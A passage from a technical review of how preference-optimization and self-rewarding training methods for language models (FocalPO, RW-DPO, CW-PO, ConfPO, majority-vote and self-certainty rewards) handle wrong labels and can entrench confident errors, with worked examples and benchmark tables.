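| −3 | 0.95 | 0.69 | −0.09 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.64 | −0.06 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

At the published setting, the method changes DPO's weights less than its description suggests. Liu and colleagues describe the weight as highest for margins close to zero, but under their formula it peaks at a margin of about −2.2. A pair with a margin of −3 keeps almost three quarters of its DPO weight and is still weighted more heavily than a pair at 0.

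The negative entries are more worrying. The factor $1+g\log p$ becomes negative when $p$ falls below $e^{-1/g}$, and training then lowers the loss by moving the policy further from the label. At $g = 0.05$ this happens at a margin of about −20. With the $\beta$ of 0.01 that Liu and colleagues used for one of their two models, the log-ratio between the answers would have to shift by 2,000 to reach that margin, so this probably never happens. At $g = 1$ the factor becomes negative at a margin of −0.54, and training on any pair that the policy contradicts by more than that would strengthen the policy's error. The reversal comes from an approximation that Liu and colleagues made when they replaced their original factor, $(1-p)^{-g}$, with $p^g$. The original reverses no pair for $g$ up to 1, but they replaced it partly because it often made the gradients undefined.

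They tested FocalPO on two chat benchmarks, in which a judge model compares each answer with one from a version of GPT-4. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 instructions, and its length-controlled win rate corrects for judges' preference for long answers. Arena-Hard has 500 harder prompts. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, FocalPO had a length-controlled win rate of 54.7 per cent on AlpacaEval 2, against 48.2 for DPO, and scored 34.6 on Arena-Hard, against DPO's 33.1. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, FocalPO scored 22.5 on AlpacaEval 2, against 20.6 for DPO, and 17.1 on Arena-Hard, against 16.4.

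Liu and colleagues also tried the opposite, multiplying the loss by $(1-p)^g$ to emphasize misranked pairs, and got lower win rates than with DPO. But they used an exponent of 1 for that version and 0.05 for their own, so the comparison is between a strong intervention and a weak one.

### Whether a win rate can reveal entrenchment

A win rate barely changes when an error becomes entrenched. If a model already says Saskatoon almost every time, making that answer more probable changes almost none of the answers the judge sees. Because a win rate is an average, gains on some questions can also offset losses on others. Two percentage points on AlpacaEval 2 amount to about 16 answers, and a method could gain more than that through better style while losing some factual questions.

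The factual and mathematical benchmarks that Liu and colleagues report are a little more informative. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, FocalPO scored higher than DPO with both Llama (59.7 against 56.3) and Mistral (55.0 against 53.1). This is some evidence that the method did not strengthen popular errors overall. On grade-school mathematics, FocalPO scored below DPO with Llama (72.6 against 75.4) and slightly above it with Mistral. But these scores are also averages over questions, so they do not show what happened to the pairs each model disagreed with at the start.

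Win rate and ranking accuracy can move in opposite directions. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, both rose early in DPO training, but as the model's parameters moved further from their starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. Finding out whether FocalPO entrenches errors would require measuring entrenchment directly on the initially contradicted pairs, under both DPO and FocalPO.

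### When the model and the label disagree

Reducing the weight of a pair whose label the model contradicts helps if the label is wrong and does harm if the model is wrong. Preference data contain many wrong labels, so both cases occur, and the margin alone does not distinguish them.

In this example, the model favours one answer by a margin of 3 in each of 1,000 pairs, and 20 per cent of the labels are flipped, independently of the model's mistakes. If the model is calibrated, it favours the truly better answer in 95.3 per cent of the pairs. The second column shows the results if it is right in only 60 per cent.

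| | Calibrated model | Model right on 60 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Model right, label flipped | 191 | 120 |
| Model wrong, label correct | 38 | 320 |
| All disagreements | 229 | 440 |
| Share of disagreements in which the label is wrong | 83 per cent | 27 per cent |

In both columns the developer sees the same margin of −3 against the label. Distrusting the label is usually right in the first case, but in the second it would usually protect one of the model's errors.

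In general, if the model is right on a share $a$ of such pairs and the flip rate is $\varepsilon$, the chance that the label is wrong when the two disagree is

$$\frac{\varepsilon a}{\varepsilon a + (1-\varepsilon)(1-a)}$$

This exceeds one half only when $a > 1-\varepsilon$, so the model should overrule the labels only on questions where it is more accurate than they are. If 20 per cent of labels are flipped, the model must be more than 80 per cent accurate on the pairs in question, which its overall accuracy does not guarantee. A model that always picks the largest city has $a = 0$ on questions where the capital is a different city, so it is wrong whenever it disagrees with the label on those questions.

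### Reliability weights

The most explicit attempt to sort wrong labels from wrong models is RW-DPO, which Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, published in October 2026. Each pair gets a reliability weight $w$ between 0 and 1, which stands for the probability that its label reports the true preference and not the opposite. With $p = \sigma(m)$ as before, the probability of seeing the label is

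$$w\,p + (1-w)(1-p)$$

A weight of 1 gives ordinary DPO, a weight of one half gives the pair no effect, and a weight of 0 reverses the preference. Training alternates between setting the weights from the current policy's margins and updating the policy with those weights held fixed. A penalty on $-\log w$ keeps the weight at exactly 1 for every pair that the policy agrees with or contradicts only mildly. For a strongly contradicted pair, the penalty stops growing beyond a certain point, so under some settings the weight can fall to 0.

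Differentiating the negative logarithm of this probability shows how hard a pair pushes towards its label:

$$\frac{(2w-1)\,p\,(1-p)}{w\,p + (1-w)(1-p)}$$

At a margin of −3, the push is 0.95 for $w = 1$, 0.08 for $w = 0.75$ and −0.05 for $w = 0$. Lowering the reliability $w$ from 1 to 0.75 therefore removes more than nine tenths of the correction, even though 0.75 sounds like moderate trust. The effect is weaker at small margins. At −0.5, the same change lowers the push from 0.62 to 0.27.

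The weights also affect the margins. The policy's margins grow during training, and removing contradicted pairs makes them grow faster because less of the remaining data conflicts with the policy. Luo and colleagues point out that a fixed threshold on raw margins would therefore flag a growing share of the data, so they divide each margin by a robust measure of the spread of all margins before computing the weights. This stops the growth in scale from triggering more flags, but it does not change which pairs the policy contradicts.

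Even perfect knowledge of people's preferences would leave some flips undetected. Suppose that the true margin $m^*$ of a pair is known, that there is one label, and that a flipped and an unflipped label are equally likely beforehand. Luo and colleagues prove that the best possible test is then wrong with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{|m^*|}}$$

This is 27 per cent for a true margin of 1 and 5 per cent for a true margin of 3. When people are nearly indifferent between two answers, an ordinary difference of opinion looks the same as a flipped label. Identifying every flip in a set of $n$ pairs requires margins somewhat larger than $\log n$, which is about 10 for 20,000 pairs. A real policy has only its own estimate of the margins.

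RW-DPO depends heavily on where it starts. Reversing every label and replacing every $w$ with $1-w$ leaves the probability of the data unchanged, so the labels alone cannot show whether most of them are right. The penalty favours the assumption that most are right, and the method starts from an ordinary DPO fit that trusts all labels. Luo and colleagues prove, for a simple linear model, that the method recovers the true preferences and detects the clear flips if this first fit points in roughly the right direction. Random flips usually leave that direction intact.

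Systematic label flips can make the model's agreement misleading even when they are a minority. If hurried annotators keep marking the largest city as the capital, DPO learns part of their rule, and the policy then disagrees with the careful annotators. Luo and colleagues note that RW-DPO stays close to such a misdirected fit. In their simulations with flips tied to an irrelevant feature, the angle between the estimated and true preference directions averaged 0.57 radians for RW-DPO, 0.59 for DPO and 0.15 for a fit on the correct labels. When such flips reached 40 per cent, no method recovered the true direction.

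In the language-model experiment, Luo and colleagues flipped labels only at random, up to 30 per cent of them. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 19,852 pairs from UltraFeedback, a set of answers from several language models that GPT-4 had rated. They then used a separate reward model to compare the trained models' answers with those of a model trained by DPO without added flips, so a win rate of 50 per cent means equally good. The comparison included PLC-DPO, a method from earlier in 2026 that mixes the loss on each pair with the loss on the same pair reversed.

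| Labels flipped | 0 per cent | 10 per cent | 20 per cent | 30 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate, DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| Win rate, PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| Win rate, RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |
| Ranking accuracy on held-out pairs, DPO | 66.7 | 65.5 | 64.8 | 65.3 |
| Ranking accuracy on held-out pairs, RW-DPO | 65.1 | 64.3 | 63.4 | 61.2 |
| Share of RW-DPO's flagged pairs that were flipped | – | 24 | 40 | 50 |

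Better detection of wrong labels is probably not the main reason for the high win rates. At a flip rate of 20 per cent, RW-DPO reduced the weight of about 3,000 pairs, but about 1,800 of those had their original labels, and it missed about 70 per cent of the flips. PLC-DPO was no better than chance at targeting flipped pairs for correction, yet its win rates were just as high. Both methods also beat DPO without added flips, although some of GPT-4's own ratings may have been wrong.

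With 30 per cent of labels flipped, RW-DPO won far more comparisons than DPO, but its ranking accuracy on held-out pairs was four percentage points lower. The method may have discarded some corrections that the model needed, though the experiment does not establish the cause. The settings that Luo and colleagues chose limited the damage by keeping every weight at or above 0.54, so the method could suppress a contradicted pair but never reverse it. This limit was sensible because at most half of the flags were correct.

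The timing of the weights matters too. Luo and colleagues used plain DPO for the first 7 per cent of updates, because an untrained policy has no margins on which to base the weights. After one pass through the data, between 17 and 42 per cent of flagged pairs had actually been flipped, depending on the flip rate. In the two-pass runs, which also used a stricter threshold, the range was 24 to 50 per cent.

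### Confidence from another model

A developer can break the link between the policy's errors and the weights by taking the confidence from a different model. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, trained a small model on a portion of the human comparisons so that it gave each answer a score $s$. The small model then labelled the remaining pairs, and its confidence set the weight of each pair in training a larger model:

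$$C = 2\,\sigma(s_w - s_l) - 1$$

Confidence-weighted preference optimization (CW-PO) weights each preference pair by the gap between a small model's scores for the two responses. A gap of 0 gives a weight of 0, a gap of 0.5 gives 0.24, and a gap of 3 gives 0.91. The small model stays fixed while the large one trains, so the large model's growing certainty cannot affect the weights.

In one test of CW-PO's DPO version, a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model labelled data for a 14-billion-parameter one. Results were measured as the share of prompts on which a reward model preferred the trained model's answer to the answer from its supervised starting point. CW-PO averaged 75.6 per cent over three datasets, compared with 73.7 for human labels and 74.8 for an earlier method that uses a small model's labels without weights. The earlier method also trains its small model differently, which Afzali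 and colleagues found to give less accurate labels, so the 0.8-point gap does not isolate the effect of the weights. In another test, with large models of 1.3 and 7 billion parameters, CW-PO used human labels for 30 per cent of the data and beat DPO trained on all the human labels by 2.4 and 5.5 points on average.

These results need some caution because each comparison is a single run and the supervised starting points differed. Afzali and colleagues trained each starting point on the answers that its set of labels marked as chosen. A weaker starting point is easier to beat, which could explain part of the gain over human labels. The small models agreed with the human labels on only 63 to 69 per cent of pairs, so either the human labels were very noisy or there were many errors for the weights to suppress.

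CW-PO's small model also has more influence over training than the policy has in RW-DPO, because it supplies the labels as well as the weights. If it confidently prefers Saskatoon, the pair enters training with the wrong answer as the chosen one and a weight close to 1. The second model adds independence only to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the policy. Afzali and colleagues drew both models from the same family, so shared training data could easily have led to shared errors, but they did not measure the overlap.

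### Training on the uncertain tokens

The model's confidence can also determine which tokens within an answer are used for training. *ConfPO* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) kept the outside labels but trained only on tokens whose probability was below the average for their answer. This rule selected about 40 per cent of the tokens at the start of training. Most of the experiments build on SimPO, a variant of DPO that drops the reference model and compares the average log-probabilities of the two answers.

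The rule relies on unlikely tokens producing larger gradients. Since $\nabla\log\pi = \nabla\pi/\pi$, a small probability tends to make the gradient large, and Yoon and colleagues confirmed a strong negative correlation between token probability and gradient size throughout training. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model, ConfPO raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 27.0 to 28.3 per cent and the Arena-Hard score from 21.1 to 23.8. Selecting the same share of tokens at random lowered the AlpacaEval win rate to 24.0 per cent. A model trained only on the high-probability tokens learned to rank the pairs on those tokens, but its win rate did not improve.

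Training can still correct a confident error under this rule, even though the rule leaves out a token like "Saskatoon" when the model gives it a probability of 0.987. Including that token would have little effect, because the gradient of its loss with respect to its own score before normalization is proportional to $1-0.987$, or 0.013. The correction comes from the chosen answer, where "Regina" has a very low probability and therefore stays in the loss. The probabilities at that position must sum to 1, so raising Regina's probability mostly lowers Saskatoon's.

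ConfPO therefore concentrates on tokens to which the model assigns low probability, while FocalPO shifts weight away from pairs whose labels have a low margin under the model. Because these measures differ, the two methods do not strictly contradict each other. But both raise win rates on the same two benchmarks, which is a further reason not to infer from a win rate that agreement with the model makes a pair more trustworthy.

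### Ordering pairs from easy to hard

Self-paced learning starts with the examples on which the model's loss is low, and it applies directly to DPO. The DPO loss on a pair is $-\log\sigma(m)$, so the low-loss pairs are those where the policy agrees with the label. The Saskatchewan pair therefore comes last if its label came from outside the model, and first if the model ranked the pair itself.

Putting the contradicted pairs last can have a similar effect to leaving them out. A developer who stops training early may never reach them, and many learning-rate schedules shrink the updates towards the end. With a common schedule that warms up for a tenth of training and then decays to zero along a cosine curve, the final ninth of the data is trained on at less than 4 per cent of the peak learning rate.

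Li, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, sorted pairs by two kinds of difficulty. One was how clearly the two answers differed in quality, according to GPT-4's scores. The other was the prompt's complexity, which they measured by sampling ten answers from the reference model and calculating how much the answers' perplexity, or average surprise, varied under a separate language model. They divided each scale into three, which gave a grid of nine cells.

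In the fixed curricula, training moved through the cells in a set order. In the self-paced version, each stage was followed by training on the unvisited cell where the policy's validation loss had fallen most during that stage. Li and colleagues also ran a control with the same stages but assigned pairs to them at random. Their results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, averaged over five runs, were as follows.

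| Order of training | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 35.2 | 28.6 |
| Staged, random assignment | 34.5 | 27.8 |
| By prompt complexity only | 35.9 | 29.3 |
| By difference in outside scores only | 38.5 | 32.1 |
| By both, best fixed order | 41.2 | 35.1 |
| By both, self-paced | 41.8 | 35.6 |

Ordering helped, since the staged control did no better than standard DPO. On 300 prompts, human evaluators preferred the best fixed curriculum to standard DPO in 58 per cent of comparisons and preferred standard DPO in 27 per cent. The curriculum's advantage was largest on the hardest cell, which suggests that leaving the hard pairs until late did not make the model learn less from them.

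Using the model's loss to set the training order added little. The gain of 0.6 points on Arena-Hard is smaller than the variation between runs, and the resulting order was close to the best fixed one. The method also leaves little room for errors to go uncorrected, because training visits every cell and the loss is measured against outside labels. Since the cells do not depend on whether the policy agrees with a pair, confident errors are likely to be scattered over several cells, and the selection rule cannot postpone them as a group.

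### Two meanings of a difficult pair

Researchers call a pair difficult when outside raters scored its two answers almost equally, and also when the model does badly on it. These are different properties, as three invented pairs show.

| Pair (chosen over rejected) | Gap in outside ratings | Policy's margin | Place when ordered by ratings | Place when ordered by the model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
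| Paris over Lyon, as the capital of France | Large | 3 | Early | First |
| One good travel plan over another | Small | 0 | Last | Middle |
| Regina over Saskatoon, as the capital of Saskatchewan | Large | −3 | Early | Last |

A small gap in ratings means that the label is nearly random, so giving the pair less weight does little harm. A high loss means that the policy contradicts the label, and the policy may be wrong. Removing the hardest pairs by rating gap discards the travel plans, while removing them by loss discards the correction about Regina.

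Recent evidence for starting with easy pairs, or keeping only those, relies largely on outside ratings. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divided UltraFeedback pairs into three groups by the gap between the two answers' ratings and trained a model with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each. Win rates fell as the gap shrank. One suspected cause is that when two answers are very similar, DPO can lower the probability of both.

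The pairs with small gaps were still useful under a different loss. In a method they call MixDPO, Pang and colleagues trained with DPO on the pairs with larger gaps, from easy to hard. They then used the 7,387 pairs with a gap below 0.5 for supervised fine-tuning, which simply raises the probability of the chosen answer. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, MixDPO had a length-controlled win rate of 14.4 per cent on AlpacaEval 2, against 9.4 for DPO. On Arena-Hard it did worse than DPO, at 16.6 against 20.4. Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 1.5 reduced MixDPO's AlpacaEval 2 win rate to 3.8 per cent.

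Pang and colleagues compared MixDPO with SelectiveDPO, which scores difficulty by a model's own DPO loss on held-out pairs and discards the hardest. SelectiveDPO had a length-controlled win rate of 8.9 per cent on AlpacaEval 2 and scored 20.5 on Arena-Hard, both about the same as DPO. MixDPO and SelectiveDPO differ in how they find the hard pairs and in what they do with them, so these results do not show which measure of difficulty is better. A fairer test would use one training procedure and vary only the measure. It would also include a separate analysis of the pairs on which the measures disagree most, those with a large gap in outside ratings that the policy confidently ranks in the wrong order.

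## What happens when agreement or certainty is itself the reward?

When labels come from outside the policy, its confidence can weaken the corrections it receives but not remove them. If the reward is the policy's own agreement or certainty, there may be no correction, and every update changes the model that produces the next reward.

### Three answers, three rounds

Suppose a model gives one wrong answer to a question with probability 0.50, the right answer with probability 0.40, and another wrong answer with probability 0.10. A developer without an answer key gives the most frequent answer a reward of 1 and the others 0. In each round, training multiplies every answer's probability by $e^{r}$ and rescales the results so that they sum to 1:

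$$p_{k+1}(a) = \frac{p_k(a)\,e^{r_k(a)}}{\sum_b p_k(b)\,e^{r_k(b)}}$$

This is the best policy under the penalized objective behind DPO, with $\beta = 1$ and the current policy as the reference. In the first round, the leading answer's weight rises from 0.50 to 1.36, while the others stay at 0.40 and 0.10. Dividing by the total of 1.86 gives new probabilities of 0.73, 0.22 and 0.05, and the next vote uses this new policy. The table compares this reward with two others, the gold label and each answer's share of the vote.

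| Round | Majority vote: wrong / right | Vote share: wrong / right | Gold label: wrong / right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 / 0.40 | 0.50 / 0.40 | 0.50 / 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.73 / 0.22 | 0.54 / 0.39 | 0.30 / 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.88 / 0.10 | 0.59 / 0.37 | 0.14 / 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.95 / 0.04 | 0.65 / 0.32 | 0.06 / 0.93 |

The right answer becomes the most probable in the first round when the reward comes from the gold label. If the reward comes from the majority vote instead, the right answer loses nine tenths of its probability in three rounds, although it started only 0.10 behind the leading answer. Vote-share rewards move the policy in the same direction as the majority vote, but more slowly.

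The error also becomes harder to correct, so it is entrenched in both senses defined earlier. Each round of gold rewards multiplies the odds of the right answer against the wrong one by $e$. At the start, one round is enough to put the right answer ahead, but after three rounds of voting, it takes four rounds of gold rewards. These counts assume that the right answer appears among the samples, which happens in 98 per cent of groups of eight at the start and in 27 per cent after three rounds of voting.

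### The sharpening theorem

In March 2026, He and colleagues published a general version of this result. Let $p_k$ be the total probability, after $k$ rounds, of all the texts that end in the majority answer. The theorem makes two assumptions:

- the majority answer stays the same in every round, which holds if the number of samples is large enough;
- every update raises $p_k$.

It concludes that $p_k$ converges to 1 geometrically, at a rate of $e^{-1/\beta}$, and that the policy converges to

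$$\pi_\infty(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\sum_{y' :\, \mathrm{ans}(y') = \mathrm{maj}_0} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y' \mid x)} \quad \text{if } \mathrm{ans}(y) = \mathrm{maj}_0, \qquad 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

where $\mathrm{maj}_0$ is the first majority answer. Every line of reasoning that led to that answer keeps its old share relative to the others, and everything else disappears. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the answer is right.

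The geometric rate comes from the full update in the worked example, whereas real training takes one small gradient step per round. A probability can keep rising and still level off below 1, so the second assumption alone does not guarantee that rate. For a single choice trained with plain policy gradients, the steps shrink as the vote nears unanimity, and the remaining probability falls roughly as $1/k$.

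The theorem also uses the latest policy as the reference in every round. If the reference stays fixed at the starting model, the penalty sets a ceiling of 0.73 in the example. But the ceiling rises quickly as $\beta$ falls. It is 0.99995 at $\beta = 0.1$, and two of the experiments described below used $\beta = 0.005$ and $\beta = 0.001$.

The assumption of a stable majority is least safe on close questions. With the starting probabilities of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10, and ties broken at random, the right answer wins about 38 per cent of votes among eight samples and about 20 per cent among 64. If the wrong answer wins the first vote and the policy makes the full update, the right answer has about a 5 per cent chance of winning the next vote of eight. Luck in the first few votes can therefore decide which answer the loop sharpens. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time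 Reinforcement Learning* makes the related point that a vote's sensitivity to sampling depends on how strongly the policy favours its top answer for each prompt.

He and colleagues extend the analysis to certainty rewards. In the simplest case, the reward is the logarithm of the probability the model gives the answer. With $\beta = 1$, each round squares every probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. In the example, the wrong answer's probability rises from 0.50 to 0.60, 0.71 and 0.86 over three rounds. All these calculations treat each question in isolation, but ordinary training does not, which is one reason wrong votes sometimes still help.

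### Noise, coupling and skew

Tan and colleagues measure three properties of a self-made reward. Let $r_i$ be the reward that sample $i$ receives, $r_i^\star$ the reward an answer key would give it, and $\tilde r_i$ the reward it would get from its own policy alone. The first two measures are

$$\rho_{\text{noise}} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \lvert r_i - r_i^\star \rvert, \qquad \rho_{\text{selfbias}} = 1 - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \lvert r_i - \tilde r_i \rvert$$

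The second is the policy–reward coupling introduced earlier. For the third measure, they split the noise into over-reward (FP), where a sample gets more than it deserves, and under-reward (FN), where it gets less. Skew compares the ratio of the two with the ratio that errors unrelated to correctness would produce, where $p_t$ is the share of right answers:

$$\rho_{\text{symbias}} = \frac{\mathrm{FN}}{\mathrm{FP}} - \frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

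A negative value means a lean towards over-reward. In the three-answer example, before any training, the measures are as follows.

| | Hard vote | Vote share |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards (wrong, right, other) | 1, 0, 0 | 0.50, 0.40, 0.10 |
| Noise | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| of which over-reward | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| of which under-reward | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Coupling | 1 | 1 |
| Skew | +0.13 | +0.26 |
| GRPO advantages (wrong, right, other) | +1.00, −1.00, −1.00 | +0.69, −0.17, −2.74 |

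For the hard vote, the noise is $0.50 \times 1 + 0.40 \times 1 + 0.10 \times 0 = 0.90$. For vote shares, it is $0.50 \times 0.50 + 0.40 \times 0.60 + 0.10 \times 0.10 = 0.50$. As the last row shows, vote shares keep some of their benefit after GRPO's rescaling. GRPO still pushes the right answer down, but much less, because the rare answer receives most of the penalty.

The skew is positive even though the example rewards a mistake. As the loop runs, over-reward from the hard vote grows from 0.50 to 0.95 and under-reward shrinks from 0.40 to 0.04, but the skew only falls towards zero. A hard vote can never make the skew negative on a single question with a wrong majority. Pooling questions can make it negative, because those with a right majority raise $p_t$ without adding errors. For instance, pooling the example with a question that the model gets right 90 per cent of the time gives a skew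 of −1.06.

To separate the effects of the three properties, Tan and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 375,000 synthetic arithmetic problems. They started from correct rewards and corrupted them in controlled ways. Flipping rewards symmetrically changed the noise, flipping them asymmetrically changed the skew, and tying them to the policy's current predictions changed the coupling.

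More noise lowered the final accuracy, and beyond a certain level training collapsed. Stronger coupling helped when the majority answer was right and hurt when it was wrong. At a fixed noise level, accuracy rose as the errors shifted from over-reward to under-reward. Tan and colleagues explain that under-reward weakens the push towards right answers, while over-reward gives wrong answers a positive advantage.

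Groups of eight samples under GRPO show the difference between rewarding a wrong answer and failing to reward a right one. If all eight answers are wrong, accurate rewards are all 0 and the policy does not change. One mistaken reward gives a wrong answer a large advantage, so training promotes an error. If all eight answers are right and one misses its reward, training discourages that response and encourages the other seven, which reach the same answer. On hard questions, groups often contain no right answer, and the only possible reward error in those groups is rewarding a wrong one.

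The experiment used one small model and artificial errors, but Tan and colleagues saw similar patterns when they trained the same way with rewards the model generated itself. The noise in the rewards accumulated and shifted towards over-reward. Coupling was lower overall when the rewards came from a judging prompt, but it could still be high on wrong answers. To remedy this, they compute rewards from an ensemble of policies.

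### Training on votes

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) compared majority-vote rewards with gold rewards on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialized in mathematics. Each update used 16 problems, with 32 sampled answers per problem. They trained separate models on three problem sets and tested them on held-out problems from AIME and AMC, two American mathematics contests.

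At their peaks, the voting runs had roughly doubled the starting model's accuracy on all three training sets. On two of the sets, voting matched the best accuracy that gold rewards achieved. On the third, DAPO, which has 17,398 harder problems, the two methods initially improved at a similar rate. The voting run then peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and declined, while the gold run kept improving slowly. When the voting run's accuracy collapsed, its reward jumped, so a developer watching only the reward would have seen an improvement.

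He and colleagues found the same rise and fall with a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, also trained on DAPO. Voting matched or beat gold rewards early on. Later the voting reward kept rising while held-out accuracy and the share of rewards that agreed with the answer key both fell. They varied the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of samples for five self-made rewards, and performance eventually declined under nearly all settings. A run that combined the most stable settings still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

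The five rewards failed in different ways:

- Majority voting and self-certainty declined most slowly and did not collapse within one pass through the data.
- Rewarding the probability of the whole answer made answers too short, because every extra token lowers that probability.
- The two entropy rewards led to repetition, because they average over tokens.

Averaging the reward over tokens encourages repetition. If a 100-token answer has an average reward of −0.50 per token, adding 400 repeated tokens at −0.01 each raises the average to about −0.11 without improving the answer.

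He and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable and that methods differ only in when it happens. They have stronger evidence that collapse can be delayed than that it is inevitable. Under voting, Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200, but for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model already fine-tuned on worked reasoning, more than 80 per cent of rewards stayed correct throughout the run. They use this variation to measure how suitable a model is for reinforcement learning, and call the measure the Model Collapse Step.

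Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, also found that the starting model matters. They trained Qwen and Llama models on 1,024 problems in each domain. With majority voting as the reward, only the Qwen model specialized for mathematics made lasting gains, in both mathematics and science. A general 3-billion-parameter Qwen model improved temporarily on science but collapsed after 500 steps.

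They then took a Llama model that had failed, pretrained it further on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, and fine-tuned it on verified worked reasoning. This model improved under majority voting. Fine-tuning on only the final solutions to the same problems did not have this effect, even after the extra pretraining. This is better evidence than a comparison of model families because these Llama models share an architecture. The result also fits the theorem, since voting can only sharpen what the starting model already favours, but the improvement depended on reasoning with externally checked answers.

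### Training on certainty

A voting reward gives no training signal on a question once every sample agrees, because all the advantages are then zero. Self-certainty has no such stopping point. Since it averages over the whole vocabulary, training can keep raising it by making unlikely tokens even less likely. In the toy vocabulary used earlier, probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 have a self-certainty of 2.08. Changing the last three to 0.0299, 0.00005 and 0.00005 raises it to 4.45, although the top token stays at 0.97.

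In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained three Qwen base models of 1.7 to 4 billion parameters on 7,500 mathematics problems, using self-certainty and two forms of entropy as rewards. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that all three rewards reduce the policy's entropy. Accuracy generally rose for about the first 20 updates (about a third of one pass through the data, at 128 problems per update) and then fell, in some cases below its starting level.

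Most of the early gain came from following instructions better, such as giving the answer in the required format. Reasoning improved only a little. Words that mark a change of direction, such as "but" and "wait", became rarer during training. This may help explain the later decline, because a model that seldom reconsiders a step has fewer chances to catch a mistake. Instruction-tuned models, which already followed the format and had lower entropy, gained little or got worse. A Qwen model specialized for mathematics was again an exception and kept improving throughout training.

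In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (October 2026), Lu, Yang and colleagues report a particularly clear case of certainty rising while accuracy fell. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with Intuitor, which rewards average self-certainty. Between steps 30 and 80, self-certainty rose from 55.03 to 61.54, while accuracy on held-out mathematics problems fell from 73.43 per cent to zero.

They then tested whether some tokens in an answer give a better signal than others. For each answer, they ranked the tokens from most to least certain and used the average certainty of only one band of that ranking as the reward. A band could contain tokens from anywhere in the answer.

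| Band used as the reward | What happened to accuracy |
|---|---|
| Most certain 10 per cent of tokens | Rose quickly, then deteriorated substantially |
| Middle 10 per cent | Reached a high peak |
| Least certain 10 per cent | Kept more of its early gain and ended at about 60 per cent |

One possible explanation is that the surrounding text often determines the most certain tokens, such as the end of a familiar phrase or a number copied from the line above. A model can raise the certainty of these tokens by writing more predictable text. The least certain tokens are more likely to include the points where the reasoning could go in different directions. Lu and colleagues did not test this explanation. They also plot only one curve for each band, so the ranking of the bands is less certain than the collapse under the full average.

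Two simpler explanations for the collapse, the graded size of the reward and too many updates, did not hold up. When the two most certain answers in each group received a reward of 1 and the rest received 0, accuracy peaked at 75.89 per cent but ended at 6.14 per cent. Discarding 40 per cent of answers at random to reduce the updates still left final accuracy at only 15.14 per cent.

One of their examples shows that certainty can rise even when an error goes uncorrected. While listing the divisors of 284, the model worked out that 284 divided by 2 is 142 but left 142 off its list. It then checked the list repeatedly without noticing the omission. The final model's answer had a self-certainty of 101.60, compared with 93.74 for the best checkpoint's answer, so the repeated checking did not lower the reward.

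Published results differ on how robust self-certainty is as a reward. Rahman et al. saw it collapse in every setting they tried, while He et al. found it among the slowest of five rewards to decline. He et al. tuned the settings separately for each reward and compared the rewards over one pass through the data, which probably explains some of the difference.

### Programs that agree

A developer can run a program, but without test cases doesn't know what it should output. *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (2026) describes a reward computed by running all the sampled programs on generated inputs. Each program's reward is the fraction of inputs on which its output matches the most common one.

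Suppose that six of eight programs that identify leap years test only whether the year is divisible by 4, and two also apply the rule for centuries. On the inputs 2023, 2024, 1900 and 2000, the programs disagree only about 1900, which was not a leap year. The six wrong programs score 1.00 and the two right ones score 0.75. The paper acknowledges that a correct program can score low when most samples agree on a wrong output.

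Certainty rewards have also done badly on code. In June 2026, *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* reported training models directly on the 279 programming problems in the LiveCodeBench v5 benchmark, without using the solutions. Over three passes, self-certainty training reduced the share of problems solved on the first try from 16 to 10 per cent. Token-entropy training was more stable, at 14 per cent. Answers became abruptly shorter around step 70, whereas with larger and more varied training data they had done so almost immediately. Allowing longer answers improved early results, but most of that gain had disappeared by step 136.

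### An entrenched answer and a constant answer

Accuracy falling to zero is a different failure from the one in the three-answer example. If voting sharpened the model's answers to each question separately and the majorities stayed stable, accuracy would converge to the share of questions whose initial majority answer was correct, which is often higher than the starting accuracy.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 70 of them, it gives the right answer with probability 0.60. The other 30 are like the three-answer example, where the right answer has probability 0.40. Its average accuracy is 54 per cent. Complete sharpening raises this to 70 per cent, because the model now always gets the first 70 right, but its chance of answering each of the other 30 correctly falls from 0.40 to zero. Errors can therefore become entrenched even while the accuracy curve is rising.

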